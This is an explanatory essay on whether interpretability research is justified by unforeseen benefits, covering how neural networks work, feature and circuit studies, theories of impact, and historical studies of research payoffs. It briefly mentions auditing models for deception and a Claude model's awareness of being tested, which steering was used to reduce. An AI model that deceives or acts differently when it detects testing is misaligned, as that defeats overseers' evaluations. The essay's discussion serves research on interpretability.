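# The argument that scientific understanding of neural networks pays off unpredictably

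## Interpretability research and the argument from unforeseen benefits

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its practitioners have many specific hopes for it, such as catching a model that deceives its users, tracing a chatbot's bad behaviour to its cause, and predicting what a larger model will do. Some also offer the general-science argument, a broader defence of a kind long familiar from other sciences. They argue that people who come to understand a technology usually gain benefits that nobody could have named in advance, so interpretability is worth doing even if nobody can spell out how it will make AI safer.

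The argument has some basis because the people who build neural networks do not know how the networks work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

### Networks that nobody designed

A neural network is a large amount of arithmetic whose details nobody wrote, unlike the instructions in an ordinary computer program. The input, such as a sentence, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every word that might come next.

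Researchers call the intermediate results activations. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. For example, a unit, or neuron, with two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −0.2 has an activation of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 when the inputs are 1 and 2, and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 when they are 2 and 1. A large model contains billions or trillions of weights, and no single weight means much.

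The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network a piece of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that came next, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of these steps, the network predicts well, but no one has decided how it should make its predictions.

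Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would simply add and carry, but researchers worked out in retrospect that the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical tool for analysing waves.

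*On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, stresses that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations. However, researchers mostly cannot tell what these numbers do.

### Features, circuits and steering

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network performs. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, shows all three steps on a small scale. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the study in full, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025)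 gives a plainer account.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The question does not contain the word "Texas", yet a pattern of activity representing Texas appeared inside the network. A pattern that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. The Texas feature fed into others that led to the answer, "Austin". A set of linked features that together carry out a computation is called a circuit.

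The model might have memorised the answer "Austin" during training, in which case the Texas activity would have played no part in producing it. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California and let the computation continue. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which would not have happened if the model had simply memorised "Austin".

Steering uses the same sort of intervention to change a model's behaviour, by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activity. The activations at one point in a network form a list of numbers, or vector, and many features correspond to particular vectors. If h is the current activity and v the vector for some concept, steering replaces h by h + αv, with α positive to strengthen the concept and negative to weaken it. Anthropic's researchers tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Without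 steering, the model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the rabbit feature was active before that line began. When the researchers subtracted it, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Steering has since had more practical uses. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how it was used to make a newer Claude model less aware that its developers were testing it.

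Much of the work is finding the features. Early researchers kept finding single neurons that seemed to represent several unrelated concepts. The most famous, in an image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers who accept this explanation often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the first network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

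### Theories of impact

Knowing how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas does not by itself make anybody safer. A theory of impact is an explicit account of the steps by which a piece of research is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. For example, researchers might learn to recognise the internal activity that accompanies deception. A developer could then check a new model for that activity before release, find it, and hold the model back. Any of these steps can fail, and writing them down lets critics identify where.

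*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) is the best-known collection of arguments for why interpretability matters. It lists 19 that were in circulation at the time. Some concern technical uses, such as auditing a finished model or intervening during training when something looks wrong. Others concern institutions. Regulators could demand more if tools existed to check compliance, and rival developers might trust one another more if each could inspect the other's systems.

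Nanda also had a small discussion group score the entries out of ten. "Force-multiplier on alignment research" came first. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and the idea is that researchers who can see why a model gives a bad answer have much richer data than researchers who see only the answer. Auditing for deception came second and auditing in general third, though auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Trust between rival developers came last. Nanda described the scores as off-the-cuff and warned readers not to take them seriously, so they are poor evidence about which theory is right. Still, the top entry is notably general, since it is not tied to a particular danger or tool and comes close to the claim that understanding helps whoever has it.

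Entry 14 on the list, "Epistemic learned helplessness", takes the argument furthest. It raises the questions "do we even need a theory of impact?" and in what world actually understanding these black boxes would fail to help. The group ranked it fifteenth. Looking back on the list, Nanda reported alternating between thinking about theories of impact day to day and simply trying to do good science. In either case, Nanda preferred keeping several theories in mind to reasoning carefully backwards from one fragile story.

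### The case for not having one

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and found most of the entries unconvincing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in an August 2023 comment with a short, clear statement of the general-science argument. Ngo said that judging interpretability by such a list was the wrong way to reason about novel research, and asked readers to imagine someone listing the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, or Galileo defending astronomy on practical grounds. To Ngo, interpretability seemed clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) works, and "this by itself is sufficient to recommend it".

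The examples reflect a view about research method. Ngo distinguished backchaining, in which a researcher starts from a desired end and reasons back to what to do today, from forward-chaining, in which the researcher looks for places where experiments give quick answers and follows them up. He thought people worried about AI risk do too much backchaining. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, had made a similar point three months earlier in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He expected researchers to gather the field's basic insights more fruitfully by following their own curiosity and taste than by working backwards from safety goals. Leo Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but insists that a healthy field also needs ways to measure its progress.

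Other defenders cite history. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists four fields that people once dismissed as obscure. The atomic bomb changed their minds about theoretical physics, encryption about number theory, and digital communication about information theory. The fourth field, neural networks, won respect only recently. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin forecasting how their theories would change the world. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, also uses the example of Galileo in his talk *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), given to a workshop of fellow researchers. The glassmakers of Murano ground lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope, showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles out, and had his salary doubled. He then pointed the telescope at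 the sky, which had no such practical use.

Bau's story supports the argument less well than it first appears to. Everyone could foresee the practical benefit, which was seeing ships early. The unforeseen benefit was a new picture of the universe, which is a different kind of benefit from a safer machine. A reader of the talk also objected, and Bau agreed, that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been wrestling with whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Curiosity driven by a large question falls somewhere between exploratory research, which has no application fixed in advance, and targeted research, which sets out to solve a specific practical problem.

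Goodfire's essay also takes an intermediate position. It predicts that the new science will bear fruit "in both expected and unexpected ways", but mostly discusses the expected ones: debugging models, editing them, and tracing faults to the training data that caused them. The essay therefore has at least one theory of impact and treats unexpected benefits as additional.

### The argument in premises

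Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Understanding how a system works has usually brought practical benefits.
2. The most valuable of these benefits were ones that nobody could have named beforehand.
3. Interpretability yields that kind of understanding of neural networks.
4. The understanding will arrive in time, and it will apply to the AI systems that matter.
5. Its benefits will, on balance, favour safety.

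Therefore interpretability deserves support without a specific theory of impact.

Ngo's comment contains only the first three premises. These are enough for someone who simply wants to know how deep learning works, but someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI also needs premises 4 and 5. Benefits don't help reduce that risk if they come too late or go mainly to whoever is building the next, more dangerous model.

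Premise 1 contains the word "usually", which makes it a claim about frequency. Potts goes further and writes that deep causal theories "always lead to" transformative new techniques and products. Four fields that proved important cannot establish either claim, because a list of obscure subjects that became important leaves out the ones that stayed obscure. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. That definition makes premise 1 trivially true, because any such understanding is useful, and leaves doubt only about premise 3, which depends on whether interpretability researchers have achieved any.

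Premise 2 is independent of premise 1. A field might pay off reliably but only in the ways its funders had planned, and then it would be sensible to ask every researcher for a plan. Premise 2 also concerns unforeseen uses rather than unforeseen findings. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that their model did not plan its rhymes and found that it did. They rightly present such surprises as a strength of their method, but an unforeseen finding becomes an unforeseen benefit only when somebody uses it in a way that its authors and funders had not named when the work began.

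Even supporters of interpretability disagree about premise 3. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to the same 2023 post as Ngo, said that a principled understanding of deep learning would be good but that basic research on interpretability would not be the way to pursue it. More recently, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, offers as a working hypothesis that the early evidence for superposition misled the field, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. If he is right, premise 3 looks much stronger than it did a few years ago. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of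 the top models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent, and Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's doubt about this new evidence for premise 3 is consistent with holding the boldest version of premise 1, because someone can be sure that deep theories bring benefits while doubting that anybody has one.

Premise 4 concerns both timing and transfer. Amodei hopes that interpretability will succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power", so the goal has a deadline. On transfer, Gao expects the systems that matter most to look very different from today's, and takes this as a reason to prefer understanding to quick fixes, since someone who knows why a method works has a better idea of when it will stop working. Olah links transfer to what researchers call universality, meaning that the same features and circuits recur across different networks. If they do, work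 on one model carries over to the next; otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each.

The defenders' own success stories illustrate the difficulty with premise 5. Potts reports that the discovery of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, led to better designs for another family of models. This is a practical benefit from understanding, of the kind premise 1 describes. But it is an improvement in capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and it may or may not have made anyone safer.

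Someone who finds each premise fairly plausible may still be unsure that all five are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and a one-in-three chance of a large benefit can be well worth funding. But the argument then depends on how large the benefit would be, and its defender has to say something about that even though, by premise 2, nobody can describe the benefit.

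### How much the conclusion claims

"Deserves support" can mean several things, so people who seem to disagree about the argument are sometimes defending conclusions of different strength. Let N be the expected value, for safety, of the foreseen benefits of interpretability. Let U be the expected value of the unforeseen benefits, minus any unforeseen harms. Let A be what the same researchers and money would achieve in the best alternative use, including any unforeseen effects.

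The modest conclusion is that U, the value of unforeseen benefits, is greater than zero, so any estimate that omits it is too low. Very few people reject this. In a later review of the 2023 critique, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that it should have been more charitable to the indirect effects of understanding models better, which had "genuine value". Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, expects fundamental understanding to produce kinds of tools nobody had imagined, but concludes only that some fundamental interpretability research is needed.

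A stronger conclusion is that unforeseen benefits make up a large part of the value (U is a large share of N + U). Shah's position is close to this. He described DeepMind's interpretability work as primarily a bet on new "affordances", which are new things researchers can do with a model and build safety techniques on. He gave examples, but said that it is very hard to predict which affordances several more years of work will bring, and that he does not usually plan current projects by working backward from the examples.

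The strongest conclusion is that unforeseen benefits are enough on their own to justify the research. U would exceed A even if N were zero, so the research would be worth doing even if every theory on Nanda's list were false. Ngo's phrase "sufficient to recommend it" reads this way, as does number 14 on the list. This conclusion doesn't settle how many people should work in the field, and Ngo did not conclude that more is always better. In the same comment, he agreed with Charbel-Raphaël that, going by the numbers in the post, people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability in junior researchers' projects.

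Unforeseen benefits can make up a large part of the value of interpretability research without being enough by themselves to justify it. Suppose the named benefits are worth 1, the unforeseen ones 9, and the alternative research 20. Nine tenths of interpretability's value is then unforeseen, but the researchers should still work on the alternative. If the named benefits are instead worth 50, the unforeseen ones 10, and the alternative 8, the unforeseen benefits would justify the work on their own, although they are a small part of its value. Even if most of the value of past research was unforeseen, it would not follow that unforeseen benefits are a good enough reason to choose one line of research over another, because the other line will have them too.

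### What exactly is unpredictable

"Unpredictable" can also mean several things. It may be unclear what kind of benefit research will bring, when it will come, who will gain from it, or whether it will turn out to be a benefit at all. Any of these can be unknown while the others are known.

Ngo's electricity example concerns kinds of benefit that nobody could foresee. Before anyone understood electricity, nobody could have described a telegraph or a refrigerator, because the necessary concepts did not exist. Much of what people hope for from interpretability is different, because they can already describe it. Nanda wrote his 2022 list in one to three hours, and it included auditing a model for deception. If interpretability is eventually used this way, people will have described that kind of use years in advance, even if other things about it are a surprise.

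Often the purpose of research is clear but its timing is not. Neural networks had a clear purpose even while much of the field mocked them as a dead end, but the sceptics misjudged whether and when they would work. A funder who wants general knowledge can wait, but for someone who needs an answer before a certain kind of AI system exists, not knowing when research will produce results is nearly as bad as not knowing how they will be used.

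Who benefits is a separate question. The Murano glassmakers perfected clear glass for their own trade, a spectacle-maker in the Netherlands applied for a patent on the spyglass, and the Venetian senate saw a military advantage in it. Interpretability could likewise benefit people well outside AI safety. Goodfire works on Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, hoping to find biological principles that the model has learned and biologists have not. Success would strongly support premises 1 and 2 but do little to address concerns about deceptive chatbots.

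A final question is whether the unforeseen result is good or bad. The first item on Potts's list of vindicated fields is theoretical physics, which he says the atomic bomb vindicated. The bomb is an excellent example of obscure research turning out to matter, but a peculiar one to choose as evidence that such research turns out well.

The argument is difficult to defend because it combines ignorance about what the benefits will be (premise 2) with some confidence that they will come soon enough, reach the right people and do more good than harm (premises 4 and 5). These premises are compatible. A life insurer cannot tell which customers will die this year but can predict fairly well how many will, because it has records of a great many similar people. A defender of interpretability could reason in the same way from a record of past sciences, if it showed how long understanding took to produce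 benefits and whom it served. Without such a record, the defender cannot keep the ignorance in premise 2 from extending to premises 4 and 5, and it becomes just as much a reason to wonder whether the research will do good at all.

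## How often research has paid off in ways nobody planned

Vannevar Bush ran the United States' scientific research during the Second World War. In 1945 he published *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report urging the government to keep paying for research in peacetime and to leave most of the choices to scientists. Discoveries important to medicine, he wrote, had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", and he was certain they would continue to. Senator Harley Kilgore instead wanted a programme aimed at particular social and economic goals, with politicians helping to decide where the money went.

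Bush's sentence is an early version of premises 1 and 2, and people who run research agencies have repeated the idea ever since. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 1946 the first head of its grants programme wrote that the bypaths of science often lead to more important findings than the main roads. In 1997, when critics in Congress and elsewhere complained that the agency's spending did not match the diseases Americans suffered from, its director, Harold Varmus, replied that research aimed in one direction frequently brings benefits in another. Heads of research agencies have an interest in believing this, but it may still be true.

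Bush's own wartime programme was an awkward example for him. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of what economists have learned about NIH funding, describes the medical part of the programme as heavily managed, with priorities based on military needs. It produced penicillin in bulk, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. Bush answered that many wartime advances had relied on earlier basic research. Both accounts can be correct, but it is hard to decide how much credit each kind of research should get.

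Since the 1960s, several teams have tried to count how often research pays off in ways nobody planned. Some started from successful products and traced the research behind them, while others started from research grants and followed what came of them. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same history.

### Twenty weapon systems

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and it wanted to know what the money had produced. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 recent systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a transport aircraft, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. They looked for science or technology that an older system of the same kind had lacked, then traced each novelty back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT*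 (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, lists 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of those a more exhaustive search would have found.

In a 1967 article in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported that only 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two in 700, came from undirected science, in which scientists follow their own curiosity. Sixty-one per cent of the events had a specific weapon system as their objective, and over 85 per cent of the technological ones came after a group working on the application had defined the problem.

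However, the teams counted only work done after the Second World War, so Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which the engineers had learned at university and used constantly, could not appear as events. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. Isenson's final report adds that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor, and its preface says that the study "did not examine the role of basic science".

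The project's lesser-known findings include four bodies of scientific work that stood out because so many systems depended on them: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was not tied to a particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the design engineers faced. This places the research between exploratory and targeted work, much like Galileo's astronomy.

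Targeted research also had uses beyond its target. More than 80 per cent of the events were applied in more than one weapon system. Planners were also often wrong about what they would need to know. At least three systems, including the Lance missile, went into development after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The record of events showed that they did not. About 41 per cent of Lance's events came after development had begun, as engineers trying to build the missile found out what they did not know.

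### The same exercise with a longer window

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had reason to dislike these results and commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid. The researchers set no 20-year limit on their search. Their history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

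About 70 per cent of the events they traced were "non-mission" research, which they defined as work motivated by the search for knowledge without special regard for its application. They concluded that in all five cases such research provided the origins from which the innovation came. They also recorded when the work took place:

| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events that had already happened | Share of mission-oriented events that had already happened |
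|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

These figures allow a rough test of how much the time window matters. Of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission. A study that looks back only 20 years would miss 70 per cent of those and count 21. If the other 30 events follow the mission-oriented pattern, it would miss 38 per cent of them and count about 19. Non-mission research would then fall from 70 per cent of the total to 21 out of 40, or a little over half. The shorter window therefore explains a good part of the disagreement with Project Hindsight, but nowhere near all of it, since Hindsight's figure was 0.3 per cent.

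Much of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from the choice of cases. Most of the weapons were improved versions of existing ones, whereas the National Science Foundation's researchers chose new civilian inventions. The first video recorder is likely to owe more to recent science than the second model of a missile does. The two studies also sorted events differently. Each TRACES team classified its own events without a detailed common scheme, and a broad reading of "non-mission" could have included a good deal of practical work. The military teams looked for ideas that led to engineering, so they could easily miss purely scientific contributions. Each sponsor also got a result that suited its budget, which seems relevant.

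Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), defend the 20-year window. They argue that if the weapons had drawn mainly on science from before the window, the number of events should have risen towards its early edge, but it fell. This is a fair point about the technological events, which made up most of the count. It is weaker for undirected science, because the TRACES researchers found that non-mission work peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation, just outside the window.

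Pirtle and Moore do accept the old complaint that Project Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so that the transistor counted for as much as a minor component. This is a serious problem for using the study to test premise 2, which concerns the most valuable benefits. If one event in 700 is worth more than all the others together, its rarity hardly matters.

### Heart surgery and newborn babies

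Politicians liked Project Hindsight's message. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that the time had come to "zero in on the targets". Two medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and in 1976 they published their own count in *Science*. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reconstructs what they did.

Comroe and Dripps asked about 40 physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. Comroe and Dripps and their consultants identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge", some combination of which was needed for each advance. Open-heart surgery, for instance, needed blood typing, anticoagulants and a machine to pump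 and oxygenate the blood. They looked through about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 as key. Of these, 41 per cent were not clinically oriented when written, and 62 per cent reported basic research.

The two percentages measure different things. An article counted as basic if the researchers had tried to find the mechanism behind what they observed, whatever their reason for wanting to know. It counted as clinically oriented if they mentioned an interest in a human disorder, even briefly, before the closing speculation. Since 62 per cent of the key articles were basic and only 41 per cent were not clinically oriented, at least 21 per cent must have been both basic and clinically oriented. The 62 per cent figure therefore cannot show that benefits were unforeseen. The 41 per cent figure is better evidence, because those researchers gave no sign of expecting a medical use, although some may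 have had one in mind without writing it down.

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies, and gave up. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their physicians and narrowed down the articles, or how far their reviewers agreed with one another. The idea of an essential body of knowledge was a deeper problem. A strict reading gave every advance the same path, from basic discovery through animal and human trials to the clinic, while a loose reading set no limit on what counted as essential.

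Doctors give antenatal steroids to women at risk of giving birth early, to help the baby's lungs mature. The treatment had been known for some time, but doctors adopted it widely only after researchers pooled the results of earlier trials in a meta-analysis. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the advance, and it is a strong example of the kind of remote source Bush described. But a researcher who counts statistics as a source has no obvious reason to exclude the mathematics behind it or the computer used for the calculations.

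Grant and colleagues then designed a more mechanical method. They surveyed people working in newborn care and selected five advances: mechanical ventilation, antenatal steroids, ultrasound, intravenous feeding, and replacement surfactant, a substance that stops the lungs' air sacs from collapsing. For each, they gathered articles published from 1995 to 1999, took the 5 per cent of references those articles cited most often, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. After a lag of about 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

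They warn against reading too much into this, because their results depended on the search terms, on where they drew the line between basic and clinical work, and on the assumption that such different advances can be compared at all. Citation counts probably also miss some of the oldest and most fundamental science, because people stop citing a discovery once it is in the textbooks. The low percentages are therefore poor evidence that basic research matters little. But they do show how unstable the earlier figure was, since the share of basic research varied tenfold between advances even within one hospital department.

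### Ninety thousand grants

All these studies began with something that worked. Comroe and Dripps's definition of a key article excluded research that led nowhere, because an article could not qualify if it had "not yet served" as a step towards one of the ten advances.

Aslan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from grants. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with standard categories, now 293 of them, covering diseases, conditions and areas of research. It does not label the resulting publications, so the researchers trained a machine-learning program on summaries of labelled grants and used it to assign categories to the publications. They called a category unexpected if a publication had it but its grant did not.

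They applied this to 90,962 grants, worth $94.1 billion, and about 1.25 million grant-publication pairs. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the publication had at least one unexpected category. On average, 40 per cent of a publication's categories were unexpected. Some of the NIH's labels nearly duplicate each other, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers also merged similar ones into 32 clusters. That lowered the two figures to 58 and 33 per cent.

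The program sometimes assigns the wrong category, which can look like a surprise. To allow for this, the researchers randomly deleted unexpected categories in proportion to how often the program had wrongly assigned each one. The share of publications with something unexpected fell only from 70 to 66 per cent, or from 58 to 55 per cent with clusters. Two experts also classified a small sample of disease research by hand, using a different system. They confirmed 18 of the 19 cases the program had marked as unexpected, and found 4 more among the 19 it had not.

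These results give some support to both Bush's supporters and Kilgore's. Most publications included categories outside those of their grant, but only 13 per cent shared none with it (11 per cent with clusters). A politician who funds research on a disease will mostly get research on that disease, with some on other things.

The researchers then looked at which grants produced the surprises. They fitted a linear model in which each coefficient is the percentage-point change in the outcome when one characteristic of the grant or publication changes and the others stay the same. The model also controls for the NIH institute that funded the grant and the year the grant began.

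| Characteristic | Chance of any unexpected category | Same, with clusters | Share of categories unexpected | Same, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant came from a targeted call | +4.35 | +4.73 | +3.50 | +2.99 |
| Grant concerned a disease | −0.02 | −1.23 | −3.30 | −3.90 |
| Grant was for clinical research | +2.58 | +2.05 | −0.91 | −1.82 |
| Grant was of the NIH's main type (R01 or equivalent) | −6.24 | −6.63 | −5.42 | −4.78 |
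| Each extra category on the grant | −1.74 | −2.69 | −3.05 | −2.91 |
| Each extra $1 million | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Each extra year between grant and publication | +0.87 | +0.95 | +0.63 | +0.58 |

All of these are statistically significant except the −0.02. The results for disease research fit the traditional view that basic science produces more surprises, while those for clinical research are mixed. The first row should trouble Bush's supporters most. In a targeted call, which the NIH calls a request for applications, officials set money aside for a narrowly defined area and invite scientists to apply. Grants from these calls were slightly more likely to produce something unexpected, while the NIH's main type of grant, which usually pays for projects that scientists propose themselves, was less likely to.

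The effect of targeted calls is small, and it shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.8 points when the model controls more fully for grant type. It is also only a correlation, and the scientists who win such grants may differ from the rest. Officials use some calls to support unconventional science that ordinary reviewers would reject, so "targeted" covers a mixture of things. Sampat reports that Kyle Myers found scientists with grants from targeted calls appeared more productive, but the difference vanished after he controlled for the individual scientists and their fields. Still, Aslan and colleagues conclude that their results seem to rule out the claim that targeted calls produce fewer surprises, and Bush's argument depends on that claim.

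The row for extra categories shows how much the results depend on the labels. A grant with more categories has fewer left that could count as unexpected, so a grant that the NIH describes broadly will seem more predictable than an identical one that it describes narrowly. The researchers acknowledge that the scientists who did the work may have expected something that the grant's summary left out.

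A paper on an unexpected topic may also bring no unforeseen benefit. If a cancer grant leads to a paper that also deals with diabetes, the paper counts as unexpected whether or not it ever helps anyone with diabetes. In one check that bears on value, the researchers repeated their count using only the most cited publications in each field, down to the top 1 per cent, and the results changed by at most 1.4 per cent. If the best research tended to be unplanned, as premise 2 suggests, the most cited papers might have been unexpected more often than the rest. They were not, although citations are only a rough guide to practical value.

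### From grants to patents

Patents come closer to measuring use. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) linked NIH grants to the publications they supported, and those publications to the patents that cited them. It covered patenting by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2005. Earlier economists had usually compared spending on a disease with results for the same disease, which misses benefits that turn up elsewhere. Following citations let the researchers trace those benefits too.

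They also had to separate the effect of the money from the NIH's choice of where to spend it. The NIH tends to fund promising areas, and companies would probably have invested in those areas anyway. To get around this, the researchers used a quirk in the agency's rules. A panel of scientists scores applications on one scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and ranks them against one another. An institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, then collects its applications from many panels and funds them in order of rank until the money runs out. An excellent application with strong competition in its panel can therefore rank below a mediocre one with weak competition, and miss out. As a result, areas with similar prospects receive different amounts of money, and the researchers could compare what followed.

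An extra $10 million in funding led to 3.1 more company patents, or roughly one for every two grants. The version published in 2019 gives an estimate of 2.3 patents. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the funding institute covered.

This is the best evidence for premise 2 among these studies, because a company that takes out a patent usually has some use in mind. But a patent in another disease area may not have surprised anyone. Azoulay and colleagues point out that scientists usually propose to study a particular process in cells, rather than "cancer" in general. A biologist may already know that the process matters in several diseases, so the funding institute's name is an imperfect record of what the scientist or the institute expected.

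The leukaemia drug Gleevec, their opening example, shows how planned and unplanned research can combine. It drew on research into genetic mutation, cell signalling and diseases of the blood vessels as well as cancer. By the end of the 1980s, scientists had learned that a mutation makes a signalling molecule called tyrosine kinase overactive in one form of leukaemia. That made the practical task obvious, and the company Novartis began a targeted search for a compound that would block the molecule.

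### Shares of successes and chances of success

People who argue for exploratory research often confuse its share of all successes with its chance of success. Suppose a country pays for 1,000 exploratory projects and 100 targeted ones, and 60 of the exploratory projects and 40 of the targeted ones are useful. A historian who traces the 100 successes will report that 60 per cent came from exploratory research, which is close to Comroe and Dripps's figure for basic research. But an exploratory project had only a 6 per cent chance of being useful, compared with 40 per cent for a targeted one. People tell stories about the 60 exploratory successes, but few have heard of the other 940 exploratory projects.

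In a 2025 study, Sampat and three colleagues found that 59 per cent of the drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 had a patent whose text cited NIH-funded research, which suggests that public research contributed to most of them. But an earlier study by Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Sampat found that most NIH grants had no such link to a company's patent. Only 8 per cent of grants led directly to a patent, and 31 per cent produced an article that a company's patent cited. Some of the other grants may yet prove useful, and patents don't capture many benefits, including better surgery and changes in people's habits.

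The evidence does not support the "usually" in premise 1 for single research projects. The premise is more plausible for a large collection of projects, because the few that succeed can make up for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that each dollar of NIH funding produced about two dollars of lifetime drug sales if they valued each drug at the average, but 70 cents if they used the median, because a few drugs earn far more than the others. A funder with tens of thousands of grants can count on some of these rare successes, but interpretability is a single field and may not produce one.

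The evidence that exploratory research is more likely to pay off than targeted research is also mixed. Li and her colleagues compared grants that concerned a disease, involved patients or came from a targeted call with other grants, and found no systematic difference in how often they led to patents. The economist Andrew Toole found that funding for basic research stimulated drug companies' own spending more than funding for clinical research did.

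The strongest result for Bush's side comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that funds researchers for long periods and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced more novel and more highly cited papers than similar scientists with NIH grants, but also more failures. They also received detailed feedback and had less paperwork, so freedom may not fully explain the difference. Surprisingly few careful studies have examined large targeted programmes, such as the American "war on cancer" of the 1970s.

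Unforeseen uses seem to be common, and to come from targeted research as well as exploratory research. Work on one missile was later used in others, and targeted medical grants led to work outside their topics at least as often as other grants did. A funder who chooses a project for a specific purpose can therefore expect some unplanned benefits too, which weakens the case for choosing projects that have no specific purpose.

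The difference in delay looks larger. In Project Hindsight, basic research aimed at an assigned problem reached a weapon system after about nine years, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more. Both figures come only from research that somebody eventually used. The teams also ignored anything from before 1945, so they could not have recorded a 40-year delay, and the true gap is probably wider. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before each innovation, which also suggests a long delay for undirected work. An agency that expects to exist for another century can wait that long, but people who want interpretability to make AI safer have a deadline (premise 4).

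## What the science of materials did for the safety of ships, aircraft and boilers

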